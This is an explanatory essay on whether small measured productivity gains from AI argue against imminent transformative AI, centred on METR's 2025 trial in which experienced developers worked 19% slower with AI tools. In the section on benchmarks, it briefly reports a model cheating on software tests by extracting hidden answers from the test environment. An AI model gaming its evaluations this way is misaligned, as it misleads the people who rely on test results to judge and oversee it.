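# Modest measured productivity gains from AI as evidence against imminent transformation

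## The argument from small productivity gains

Millions of people now use artificial intelligence (AI) at work, but careful studies have mostly found modest or mixed effects on their productivity. In one 2025 trial, experienced programmers even took longer with AI tools than without them. Sceptics infer that a technology that does so little for the people best placed to use it is unlikely to transform the whole economy within a few years.

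*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. A *timeline* is a forecast of when such AI will arrive, usually a probability distribution (say 10% by one year and 50% by a later one). Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that people use the word for several different milestones. The differences matter here because AI could automate AI research at a handful of companies well before it affects any national statistic. The argument from small productivity gains is against short timelines, some of which are now very short. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027.

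### The premises

1. If AI were near transformative capability, skilled people who use it at work would already gain a lot from it.
2. Well-designed studies find small or mixed gains.
3. So transformative AI is probably not near.

The conclusion would follow if both premises were certain, but neither is, so the argument can only make the conclusion more likely. Small gains would be expected if transformation were decades away and less expected if it were two years away, but people disagree about how much less. A reader can accept every study behind the second premise and still reject the conclusion if they think gains at work stay small until quite late and then jump.

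### Measuring a gain

Much of the evidence comes from software, where work leaves a detailed record. Programmers submit a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which colleagues review and then merge or send back. Many programmers now use a *coding agent*, an AI system that reads, edits and runs code over many steps with little human input.

Suppose a company compares staff who use AI with staff who don't. The keen users may already have been faster, or they may save AI for the tasks it suits. In either case, the company would credit AI with a difference it did not cause. Statisticians call this a *selection effect*, meaning that the people or tasks in the study differ systematically from those left out. A *randomized trial* addresses this by assigning AI to tasks or people at random, so that other differences average out.

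Even a good trial gives an estimate with a margin of error. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. If a trial finds that AI cuts working time by 10%, with an interval from a 25% cut to a 5% increase, the data are consistent with a tool that saves time and with one that slightly slows work. Such a result doesn't prove that AI does nothing, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

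Trials usually report a *time change*, the percentage change in the time to finish a task when AI is allowed. Negative means faster, positive means slower. Economists care more about *output per hour*, how much a person finishes in an hour of work with AI relative to without. The conversion is

output per hour = 1 / (1 + time change).

If someone writes a report in 60 minutes alone and 45 minutes with AI, the report takes 25% less time. Output per hour rises by a factor of 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33, so the person finishes a third more reports in a day.

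| Time change | Minutes for a 60-minute task | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| +20% | 72 | 0.83 |
| 0% | 60 | 1.00 |
| −20% | 48 | 1.25 |
| −50% | 30 | 2.00 |
| −80% | 12 | 5.00 |
| −90% | 6 | 10.00 |

The scale stretches at the fast end. Moving from −80% to −90% saves only six more minutes, and it doubles output.

This has a direct bearing on whether skilled users "would already gain a lot". Imagine a ten-hour job in which AI takes over six hours' worth of steps, but the worker has to spend three hours checking the result. She now needs seven hours: a time change of −30%. Make the AI reliable enough that she can skip the checking, and she needs four (−60%). If the AI then learns the remaining steps too, the job needs none of her time. A trial at the first stage would report a modest gain two improvements short of full automation. (The sceptic has a fair reply: the last four hours may be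 the hard part, and may stay hard for decades.)

The formula also assumes that the worker would have done the task anyway and spends the saved time on more of the same work. Often neither is true. A programmer who builds a dashboard in an hour instead of a day has a large *speed gain*, but if nobody much needed the dashboard, her *value gain* (the increase in the total value of her work) is small.

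Economists use two further measures for firms and countries. *Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. *Total factor productivity* is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. A bakery that buys a second oven and bakes more bread with the same staff raises its labour productivity. Its total factor productivity rises only if it gets more bread out of the same staff and ovens.

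### Two versions of the argument

People who make this argument may be claiming either of two things, and it isn't always clear which.

On the capability version, if AI systems were close to doing most skilled work, experts who willingly use them would do their own work far faster. In trials they don't, so the systems must still lack something important. On the diffusion version, however capable AI is, firms will need years to trust it, reorganise around it and find profitable uses for it. In May 2026, when a new record for AI autonomy was attracting attention, the newsletter Faster, Please! argued in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that a record alone won't persuade companies to hand over the work.

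A randomized trial provides evidence mainly about capability. The experimenters hand out the tool, so the result reveals little about how fast firms would have adopted it. National productivity figures provide evidence mainly about adoption, since they would stay flat even if an excellent tool went unused. Citing flat national figures to show that AI is weak therefore confuses capability with adoption, as does answering a concern about slow adoption with a benchmark score.

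Evidence from inside AI companies is useful because slow adoption can hardly explain weak results there. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the median researcher at OpenAI used about $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026. The agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, double the 23% they finished in March. So even among the heaviest users in the world, agents working alone failed on more than half of these tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and writer Ramez Naam draws a harsher conclusion from company data. He estimates that the real tasks AI completes 80% of the time are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after his own adjustment to the OpenAI figure, in AI's favour, for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. Both sets of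 numbers partly support the capability version of the argument, but an agent that fails alone may still save a person a good deal of time.

Either obstacle would delay transformative AI, because the definition requires an effect on the economy. Slow diffusion is much less reassuring to someone worried about AI speeding up AI research, because only a few companies need to adopt it for that to happen.

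### The contrast with benchmarks

The argument is forceful because AI systems have improved quickly on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. If they had improved slowly, small productivity gains would be unsurprising. Most benchmark scores are hard to relate to work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to fix this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) by expressing performance in terms of how long tasks take people.

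A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks the results. METR pays experts to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the model several times on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human completion time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to the human's working time, not the model's, since the model is typically several times faster on tasks it can do.

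By late November 2026 the measured time horizon had risen from half a minute to about a working week, and the original test could no longer measure the longest horizons reliably. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the last with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable, because only five of the 228 tasks are that long, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports. In June, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR (2026) treated the model's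 cheating, such as extracting hidden answers from the test environment. On 20 November METR published results from a suite with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models now reach about a human work week, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months, and adds that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. Models are still far from the ceiling on other tests. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the best model scores 12% on the benchmark of high-value professional work introduced in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and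 Patel, 2026).

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, including the uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift any single model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds a clear acceleration since 2024 on several measures, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to verify.

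A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. Measured gains at work are only 10 or 20%, which sceptics take as a sign that benchmarks exaggerate progress. Part of the mismatch arises because trials take time to run and publish. With a doubling every four months, the tools in a trial from spring 2025 were about five doublings behind those of late 2026, roughly a thirtyfold difference in horizon.

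A time horizon was also never a measure of usefulness. Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, wrote a note for METR in January 2026 to correct people who read too much into it. He explains that an eight-hour horizon does not mean people can hand eight-hour jobs to an AI. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and when a better system does fail, it will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to sort out. Horizons also vary by field, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software. Because the tasks are self-contained, METR compares its horizons to what a new hire or freelancer could do in the time, not an expert who already knows the project. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar. Kwa says that turning a horizon into a speed-up would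 require knowing how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing the rest by hand. The benchmark contains none of that information, so long horizons and small productivity gains can both be real.

### What a reader has to settle first

Anyone inclined to accept the conclusion needs answers to these questions, and it helps to take them in this order.

1. How solid is the 2025 slowdown, and for which programmers, tasks and tools does it hold?
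2. Do other trials agree with it once their results are on one scale?
3. What can researchers still learn when developers refuse to work without AI and no comparison group remains?
4. What happens between a high benchmark score and a finished piece of work that eats up the gain?
5. Do software teams deliver more with AI, or do they only write more code?
6. Do company surveys, profits and pay show gains that trials of single tasks would miss?
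7. How much growth do savings on individual tasks add up to across a whole economy?
8. Do national productivity statistics show an effect yet, and would they if there were one?
9. How much does AI speed up the laboratories that build it, where a gain could bring the next system sooner?
10. If the gains really are small, does it follow that transformation is far off, and on which version of the argument?
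11. By how many percentage points, or years, should a forecaster then move a timeline?

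## The 2025 trial in which AI slowed experienced developers

In the first half of 2025, a team at METR let skilled programmers use AI on some of their own work but not on the rest. Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

The trial's design is a good reason to take its result seriously. Earlier experiments mostly gave programmers artificial exercises or, when they used real work, counted lines of code, commits or pull requests. Those counts can rise without anyone getting more done, because AI can write wordier code and a programmer can split one pull request into three. METR instead timed programmers on real tasks defined in advance.

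### How the trial worked

The 16 developers all contributed to open-source software, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. Most had over a decade of experience. Each worked in a *repository* (a project's code and its history) that they already knew well. On average, they had worked on it for five years and saved 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had demanding reviewers. They included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and GHC, the main compiler for the Haskell language.

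1. Each developer listed real *issues*, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and broke up the ones that looked likely to take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long every task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the tasks in any order, usually while recording the screen, submitted a pull request for each and made the changes that the reviewer asked for.
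5. The developer reported the minutes of active work before and after the review.

One task was to fix a function that splits text into sentences, because it treated each extra exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a new sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI or 45 minutes with it. The task was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and it took 24 minutes.

The developers earned $150 an hour and finished 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average. They could use AI on 136 of the tasks but not on the other 110. When AI was allowed, most of them worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and coding agent, for which the researchers provided subscriptions and a short live training. They mainly ran it with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. They could also choose other tools, or use no AI if they thought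 it wouldn't help. On the tasks without AI, they couldn't use even AI autocomplete, though they could still use search engines.

Defining the tasks before randomizing them kept AI from influencing what counted as a task. The trial randomized tasks rather than developers, so each developer worked both with and without AI, and the comparison doesn't depend on whether the keener or more talented developers happened to get AI.

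### From raw times to 19%

The trial estimates the time change, which Becker and colleagues write as

S = (mean time with AI allowed) / (mean time with AI disallowed) − 1.

Put the raw averages into this formula and the answer is +34%, well above the published figure. The coin flips had happened to send slightly harder tasks to the AI side. By the developers' own forecasts, those tasks would have taken 116 minutes on average without AI, and the others 106. The researchers corrected for this with a regression, which means that they found the values of α, β and δ that best fit the equation

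log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

across all 246 tasks. Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. The δ term absorbs differences in difficulty, and β is the difference that remains between tasks with and without AI.

The regression uses logarithms because tasks ranged from minutes to hours, and a useful tool is more likely to shorten every task by 10% than by ten minutes. A fixed percentage change is a fixed amount on a log scale, so a single β can describe the effect on both short and long tasks. A few very long tasks also have less influence than they would on a plain average. The percentage change in completion time is S = e^β − 1. With β at about 0.174, e^β is 1.19, so tasks took 19% longer.

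The adjustment introduces no bias, because the developers made their forecasts before the coin flip. The final conversion gives the ratio of average times only if the unpredictable part of a task's length varies equally with and without AI. If AI made that part more variable, with more tasks taking unusually little or unusually long time, the true ratio would be higher than e^β. The researchers checked how well the equation fitted and found no sign of a problem.

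METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39% for the change in task time, which corresponds to output per hour of 0.98 to 0.72 times the level without AI. On the log scale, the estimate is about 2.2 standard errors from zero, so a slowdown in this group is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

Nobody had predicted the slowdown. The researchers also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning for forecasts, and paid them a small amount for accuracy.

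| | Time change | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | −39% | 1.64 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.61 |
| Forecast by the developers, before the work | −24% | 1.32 |
| Estimate by the developers, after the work | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

By the end, each developer had done eight or nine tasks with AI on average, but they had barely changed their minds about how it affected their speed. They were reasonably good at estimating how long tasks would take, and their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. They overestimated how much time AI would save overall, but they could tell roughly which tasks it would help with more. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected to save the most time (a third or more), and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank.

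### Where the time went

The researchers had people label 143 hours of screen recordings, 29% of the total working time, in steps of about ten seconds. After they discarded recordings that were faulty or didn't match the reported times, 84 hours from 74 tasks remained. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead, they wrote prompts, waited for output (about 4% of their time), and checked and cleaned up what came back (9%). They were also idle somewhat more.

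At those rates, if a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, the developer spends about 5 of the 119 minutes waiting for the AI and about 11 checking its output. The AI therefore adds about 16 minutes, not counting prompting, and the time saved on typing and searching was evidently smaller than the time added. These shares are rough because the labellers gave priority to short recordings and developers often didn't record small fixes after a review.

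### Why AI might have slowed them

The slowdown is puzzling because nobody had to use AI. A developer who noticed that it was slowing the work could have stopped using it, so the worst outcome should have been no change in speed. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations in the first version of their paper and 21 in a later version. They found some evidence for five, but none is a proven cause because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

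The first is over-optimism, which would explain why developers kept using AI while it slowed them down. They had no reason to stop if they believed it was saving them a fifth of their time.

The developers also knew their projects very well. AI slowed them more on tasks where they rated themselves as experienced, and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. AI seemed to help with unfamiliar tasks. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain steps, such as saving a change) thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

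Another possible reason for the slowdown is the size and complexity of the repositories. Developers complained that the AI made odd edits in unrelated parts of the code, which they had to find and undo. One developer thought that it had introduced as many errors as it fixed during a large restructuring. The earlier experiments that found large gains had mostly used small, new projects.

The AI's low reliability added to the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor. Three quarters of the developers read every line of AI code they used, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to get the AI to solve a problem, then threw away all of its code and wrote the solution himself.

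The last of the five is knowledge that nobody has written down. A longtime contributor knows that some ugly line has to stay because old data depend on it, but the model lacks that information. The maintainer of jsdom, which imitates most of a web browser in JavaScript, later described how this affected his nine tasks with AI. The agent he used to write tests ignored conventions shown in many examples in neighbouring folders. Another model produced long arguments for a constant that does not exist in the web standard he was implementing. He would have accepted the style problems on a throwaway project, but consistency matters in a million lines of code, so he kept checking and re-prompting. Looking back, he was not surprised that AI had felt fast while slowing him down.

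The evidence counted against six other explanations for the slowdown, including several that would have undermined the result. Developers weren't limited to outdated models. They used AI on 84% of the labelled tasks that allowed it, and broke the ban on only three of the 54 labelled tasks that didn't. The slowdown wasn't simply due to an unfamiliar editor either. Cursor is a modified version of VSCode, the most popular code editor, and developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with AI.

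The remaining explanations have mixed or no evidence, and two would change what the slowdown means. Developers may have done more within each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code relative to the task's forecast length, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.16), and those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the rest. Alternatively, developers may have accepted slower work because it was easier. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, and the jsdom maintainer found that AI turned repetitive test-writing into a sort of game, although he doubted it was any faster. A trial that times single tasks would not show whether developers end the day less tired and get more done over the week.

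### The disputed learning curve

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Perhaps they were still learning to use it, and it would have sped up practised users.

The data give little support to the idea that inexperience with Cursor explains the slowdown, at least over the range of experience they cover. AI slowed developers who had used Cursor before about as much as it slowed the others. Leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI made no real difference, and there was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The experts had also predicted large time savings even though the researchers had told them that only a quarter of the developers had used Cursor, which was an underestimate.

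The paper originally counted one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. This developer was about 25% faster with AI, and critics emphasized the result. A second developer later got in touch to correct a mistake. He had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial, and AI had slowed him down. Becker and colleagues report in a footnote that adding his tasks to the group moves its estimate from roughly 25% faster to roughly zero. The evidence for a speedup after 50 hours now comes from two developers, one faster with AI and one slower.

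The trial can't rule out that using AI well is a skill that takes hundreds of hours to learn. Testing this would be hard, because heavy users may get worse at working without AI, which would partly explain why they looked faster with it. The jsdom maintainer, who had hardly used coding agents before, doesn't blame inexperience for his results and thought the agent was easy to learn. He sees more promise in running several agents at once and reviewing their work in turn. Developers in the trial sometimes worked on several tasks at once, but he did his one at a time, and the researchers hadn't designed the trial to measure work with parallel agents.

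### Small numbers, self-reports and hourly pay

How much the small sample of 16 developers matters depends on the question. For the effect on these particular developers, the relevant sample size is the 246 randomly assigned tasks. Generalising further means treating the 16 as a sample of some larger group, which adds uncertainty because different developers could have taken part. The interval hardly changed when the researchers allowed for similarities among each person's tasks, but it became somewhat wider when they simulated drawing a different set of developers. The published interval starts at +2%, so it wouldn't have to widen much to include zero.

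Results for individual developers are much noisier still. The researchers estimated that three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, but one developer later learnt that the interval for AI's effect on his own tasks ran from 40% less time to 200% more.

A second worry is that developers reported their own times, and people who so badly misjudged AI's effect on their speed might have misjudged those times too. On the tasks with usable screen recordings, however, the slowdown was 25% when measured by the length of the recordings and 24% when measured by the reported times.

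| Version of the analysis | Time change |
|---|---|
| Published estimate | +19% |
| Without 25 early tasks that used another randomization method | +20% |
| Only developers who finished every task assigned to them | +21% |
| Only developers with similar editors in both conditions | +24% |
| Extreme assumptions about review time on 27 unreviewed tasks | +14% to +23% |
| Raw averages, with no adjustment for difficulty | +34% |

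The table makes it unlikely that the slowdown comes from an arbitrary choice in the analysis. But because every row uses data from the same 16 developers, the table doesn't show whether 16 others would have been slower too.

Some readers objected that hourly pay gave developers no reason to hurry. The pay was the same with and without AI, so it would bias the result only if AI made it easier to dawdle. The extra idle time in the recordings makes that conceivable. The forum developer said he tends to go on social media while a prompt runs and stay there long after it has finished, though he did so much less during the trial. The researchers considered paying a bonus for each finished task but decided against it because developers might have split up their tasks or lowered their standards.

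The same developer had held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also left out open-ended new work, because it was hard to describe as a neat task. If others did likewise, the trial missed some of the work on which AI helps most, and that problem is harder to answer. It became far bigger when METR tried to repeat the trial in late 2025. The developer also thought the models had improved so much between February and July that the result would soon be out of date.

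### How far the result reaches

Many people objected that an expert in a huge, mature codebase is close to the worst case for AI. Becker and colleagues largely agree. They think their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and they don't claim that their developers' work represents most software work, let alone other occupations. The trial can't exclude gains from using the same models better, for example by having an agent make many attempts and picking the best one. Becker and colleagues also considered it quite possible that future systems would speed up these developers on the same projects. In an early test, agents working alone on some of the repositories could often write the core of a solution, but the code wasn't ready to merge.

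The worst case is still a fair test of the capability version of the sceptical argument, because a lot of valuable work happens on large, old projects. In early 2025, AI did not speed up these experts when they worked on such projects. The trial is therefore decent evidence that transformative AI had not arrived by then, which few people disputed, but much weaker evidence about how far off it was.

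METR considered the slowdown a less robust finding than people's poor judgement of how much AI speeds them up. In August 2025 it said it had considered making "Developers Overestimate Speedup" the message of its main chart. The statistical evidence for that message is stronger, since the measured effect is about 2.2 standard errors from zero but about five from the 20% time saving that developers believed in (ignoring the uncertainty in that belief). Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, at the favourable end of the confidence interval, developers would still have overestimated their output per hour by more than a quarter. The misjudgement also seemed more likely to occur in other settings, whereas different ways of working or a better model could easily turn the slowdown into a gain.

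METR still made the slowdown its headline result. The team was confident that it had measured a real effect in this group, and the effect was hard to reconcile with its earlier finding that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. Playing down the slowdown would have misled others if the researchers were overrating AI.

The gap between the developers' beliefs and the measured result relies on one survey answer from each developer, given after the trial ended, and some may have reported how easy the work felt more than how long it took. The gap is still a good reason to distrust a programmer who claims to be 20% faster with AI, but it can't be used to correct the claim, because the size of the error could differ with other people, tools and tasks.

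## Putting other trials on a common scale

METR's 19% slowdown is unusual because most published trials of AI at work report gains, with headline figures from about 14% to 56%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because some measure time saved and others extra output, and some cover everyone who had access to a tool while others cover only those who used it.

### Two conversions

The best-known figure comes from a 2022 experiment on GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as people typed. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server as fast as they could. Among those who finished, the average time was 71.17 minutes with Copilot and 160.89 without it. The time change is 71.17 / 160.89 − 1 = −55.8%, so

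output per hour = 1 / (1 − 0.558) ≈ 2.26.

At those rates, a programmer with Copilot would write nine of these servers in the time one without it would write four. People often repeat the result as "56% faster", which sounds like 1.56 times the output per hour.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Developers who used Copilot completed 26.08% more pull requests a week. This figure is already a measure of output, so the conversion runs the other way:

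time change = 1 / 1.2608 − 1 ≈ −21%.

That holds only if the developers spent as many hours coding as before, because the main result counts pull requests per week, not per hour. A developer who skipped meetings to write more code would look faster than she was.

Converting the results to output per hour changes how the studies compare. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) estimated that AI cut the time for a programming task at Google by 21%, and noted that this was close to the 26% from the three companies. In output per hour the two results are even closer, at 1.27 and 1.26 times the output without AI. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) write in *Vibe Coding* that the three-company study roughly halved the earlier 55% figure, but in output per hour the gain fell from 126% to 26%, a drop of about four fifths.

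Even that drop is uncertain, because the margins of error are wide. Converted to output per hour, the 95% interval runs from 1.27 to 9.1 for the freelancers, from about 1.06 to 1.46 for the three companies and from 0.97 to 1.67 for Google. A value of 1.3 or 1.4 lies inside all three intervals. METR's interval, 0.72 to 0.98, doesn't overlap with the three companies' interval, so the slowdown needs an explanation more than the differences among the gains do.

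### Having a tool and using it

Many people who are given a new tool don't use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers who got access to Copilot in September 2022 signed up within two weeks. Two reminder emails the following February raised the share to 42.5%. Cui and colleagues' 26% is therefore an estimate for developers who took up the tool.

Suppose a company offers a tool to 100 people chosen at random, and 40 of them use it. The group's output rises by 10% compared with a group that wasn't offered the tool. If the other 60 gained nothing, the 40 users must have gained 25% on average, because 0.4 × 25% = 10%.

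*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effects of both access and regular use. The trial followed 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside the company's email, document and meeting software. Access cut the time spent on email by an average of 1.3 hours a week. For people who used the assistant in at least half of the weeks, the estimated reduction is 3.6 hours, or 31% of the 11.7 hours that the average worker had spent on email before. The ratio of the two reductions implies that access turned about 36% of workers into regular users. The 3.6-hour estimate assumes that occasional users saved no time. If they did save some, the method credits it to the regular users and the estimate is too high.

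Spending 31% less time on email means an output per hour of 1.45 for email alone. But the 3.6 hours saved are only 9% of a 40-hour week. If regular users spent all of that time on equally useful work, their output per hour across the whole job would be about 1.10. For the average worker with access, it would be about 1.03.

It's unclear whether the freed time produced anything. Suggestive evidence showed regular users finishing documents 5 to 25% faster, but they didn't write noticeably more of them, and they spent as long in meetings as before. The researchers logged activity in the software without seeing the content, and they say they lack a clear measure of productivity. Dillon and colleagues disclose that three of the four authors worked for Microsoft at the time, though they had full discretion over the results.

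The estimate for users is relevant to the capability version of the sceptical argument, and the estimate for everyone with access to the diffusion version. Dillon and colleagues' trial offers some support for the diffusion version. All the firms had volunteered for an early trial, yet average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. A worker's firm predicted use better than the worker's previous habits with email, documents and meetings did.

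### The trials side by side

Results from studies of other occupations can be harder to convert to output per hour. Dell'Acqua and co-authors tested consultants at Boston Consulting Group on 18 tasks that imitated their daily work, and Cui and colleagues summarise the gain as 12 to 25%. If a 25% gain refers to extra output, output per hour is 1.25 times the level without AI, but if it refers to time saved, the figure is 1.33.

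Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support agents by 14%. The company introduced the assistant in stages, without randomizing who got it first, and the researchers compared agents who already had it with agents who were still waiting. This comparison can mislead if the agents who got it first were about to improve anyway.

In January 2026, Shen and Tamkin published a randomized trial at Anthropic on learning a new library (a package of reusable code). Michels and colleagues report that junior engineers with AI finished slightly faster than those without it but scored markedly lower on a comprehension quiz.

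| Study and year | Participants | Tool | Kind of task | Outcome measure | Reported effect | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | 95 freelance programmers | GitHub Copilot, 2022 | One small web server | Time to pass 12 tests | 55.8% less time | 2.26 |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | 96 Google engineers | Google's own coding tools, 2024 | One set task in unfamiliar code | Time in the code editor and related tools | 21% less time | 1.27 |
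| Cui and colleagues, 2025 | 4,867 developers at three companies | GitHub Copilot, 2022–23 | Everyday work | Pull requests per week | 26% more, among users | 1.26 if hours are unchanged |
| Becker and colleagues, 2025 | 16 open-source developers | Mostly Cursor with Claude, 2025 | Real tasks in their own projects | Reported working time | 19% more time | 0.84 |
| Shen and Tamkin, 2026 | Junior engineers | AI assistant | Learning a new library | Time, then a quiz | Marginally less time, lower scores | Just above 1 |
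| Dell'Acqua and co-authors, 2023 | Consultants | Generative AI | 18 imitation work tasks | Productivity on the tasks | 12–25% gain | 1.12 to 1.25 or 1.33 |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025 (not randomized) | Customer support agents | AI chat assistant | Everyday work | Productivity | 14% gain | 1.14 |
| Dillon and colleagues, 2025 | 7,137 office workers | Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2023–24 | Everyday work | Hours spent on email | 31% less, among regular users | 1.45 on email, at most about 1.10 from email savings over the whole job |

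### Set tasks and everyday work

Peng and colleagues' task suited Copilot very well. The server only had to read a piece of text in a standard format and return another, without handling real network traffic, and the programmers could see the 12 tests their code had to pass. They also had a strong reason to hurry, since the pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. The averages leave out the programmers who never finished, 10 of the 45 with Copilot and 15 of the 50 without it. If those people were mostly slow, including them would probably have increased Copilot's measured advantage.

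The Google team started from that task and designed a harder one. Engineers received ten files with 474 lines of code and had to add a service that logged messages from a made-up product, update the build and test files, and get every test to pass. Those with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes for those without it. The published 21% comes from a regression on log time that adjusts for seniority, daily coding hours and previous use of AI tools. The unadjusted difference in log time was statistically significant (p = 0.038), but the adjusted one was not (p = 0.086). The engineers knew Google's systems but hadn't seen this code, whereas METR's developers had worked on theirs for years.

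Across these three trials, the gain shrinks as the code gets larger and more familiar, from 2.26 to 1.27 to 0.84. Michels and colleagues similarly propose that AI saves time on new code, and that the saving shrinks or reverses in mature projects. They think this would account for most of the disagreement between studies, but they note that none of the studies they reviewed was designed to test it. A proper test would give the same developers the same tools for both new code and mature projects.

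Cui and colleagues' result fits poorly with the idea that AI helps less on large, familiar projects. Their developers completed 26% more pull requests while doing ordinary work at large companies, much of it presumably on old code. Either familiarity and project size matter less than the other three trials suggest, or pull requests overstate the gain.

### Counts that AI can inflate

METR fixed its tasks in advance. At Google and in the web-server trial, everybody did the same task and was finished when the tests passed. Cui and colleagues had no fixed tasks, so they counted what developers submitted. They argue that the size of a pull request is fairly stable within a company because colleagues share conventions about it. That is plausible for the autocomplete tool they studied, but riskier to assume for a coding agent, which can produce whole pull requests.

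Copilot users also saved 13.6% more changes to their code and compiled it 38.4% more often. Output per hour is therefore 1.14 if measured by saved changes, 1.26 by pull requests and 1.38 by compiles, and the lowest of these is not clearly different from 1. Frequent compiling may just mean that people were trying out the AI's suggestions. Pull requests are a sensible main outcome, but no public plan fixed that choice in advance. Peng (2024), a co-author, registered the study only in October 2024, after all three experiments had ended.

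The data are also very noisy. Developers in the Microsoft experiment had averaged about 0.86 pull requests a week before it began, and in most weeks a developer completed none. At that rate, a 26% gain is one extra pull request every four or five weeks. The journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* also reports that results varied between the three companies. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) reports that some trials that randomly assigned AI to developers in their normal jobs found no significant change in merged pull requests, while others found a significant increase.

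Studies of public GitHub activity, which use natural comparisons instead of assigning tools, mostly point to modest gains. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes one study that associates generative AI with 2.4% more saved changes. If hours and the size of a change stayed the same, output per hour would be about 1.02 times its level without AI.

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or something related to it. In the papers that explicitly studied productivity, 71% of the findings based on people's perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. METR's developers, who felt faster while working more slowly, fit this pattern. But the freelancers in the web-server trial guessed that Copilot raised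 their productivity by 35%, far below the measured gain, so simply marking down self-reports won't reliably correct them.

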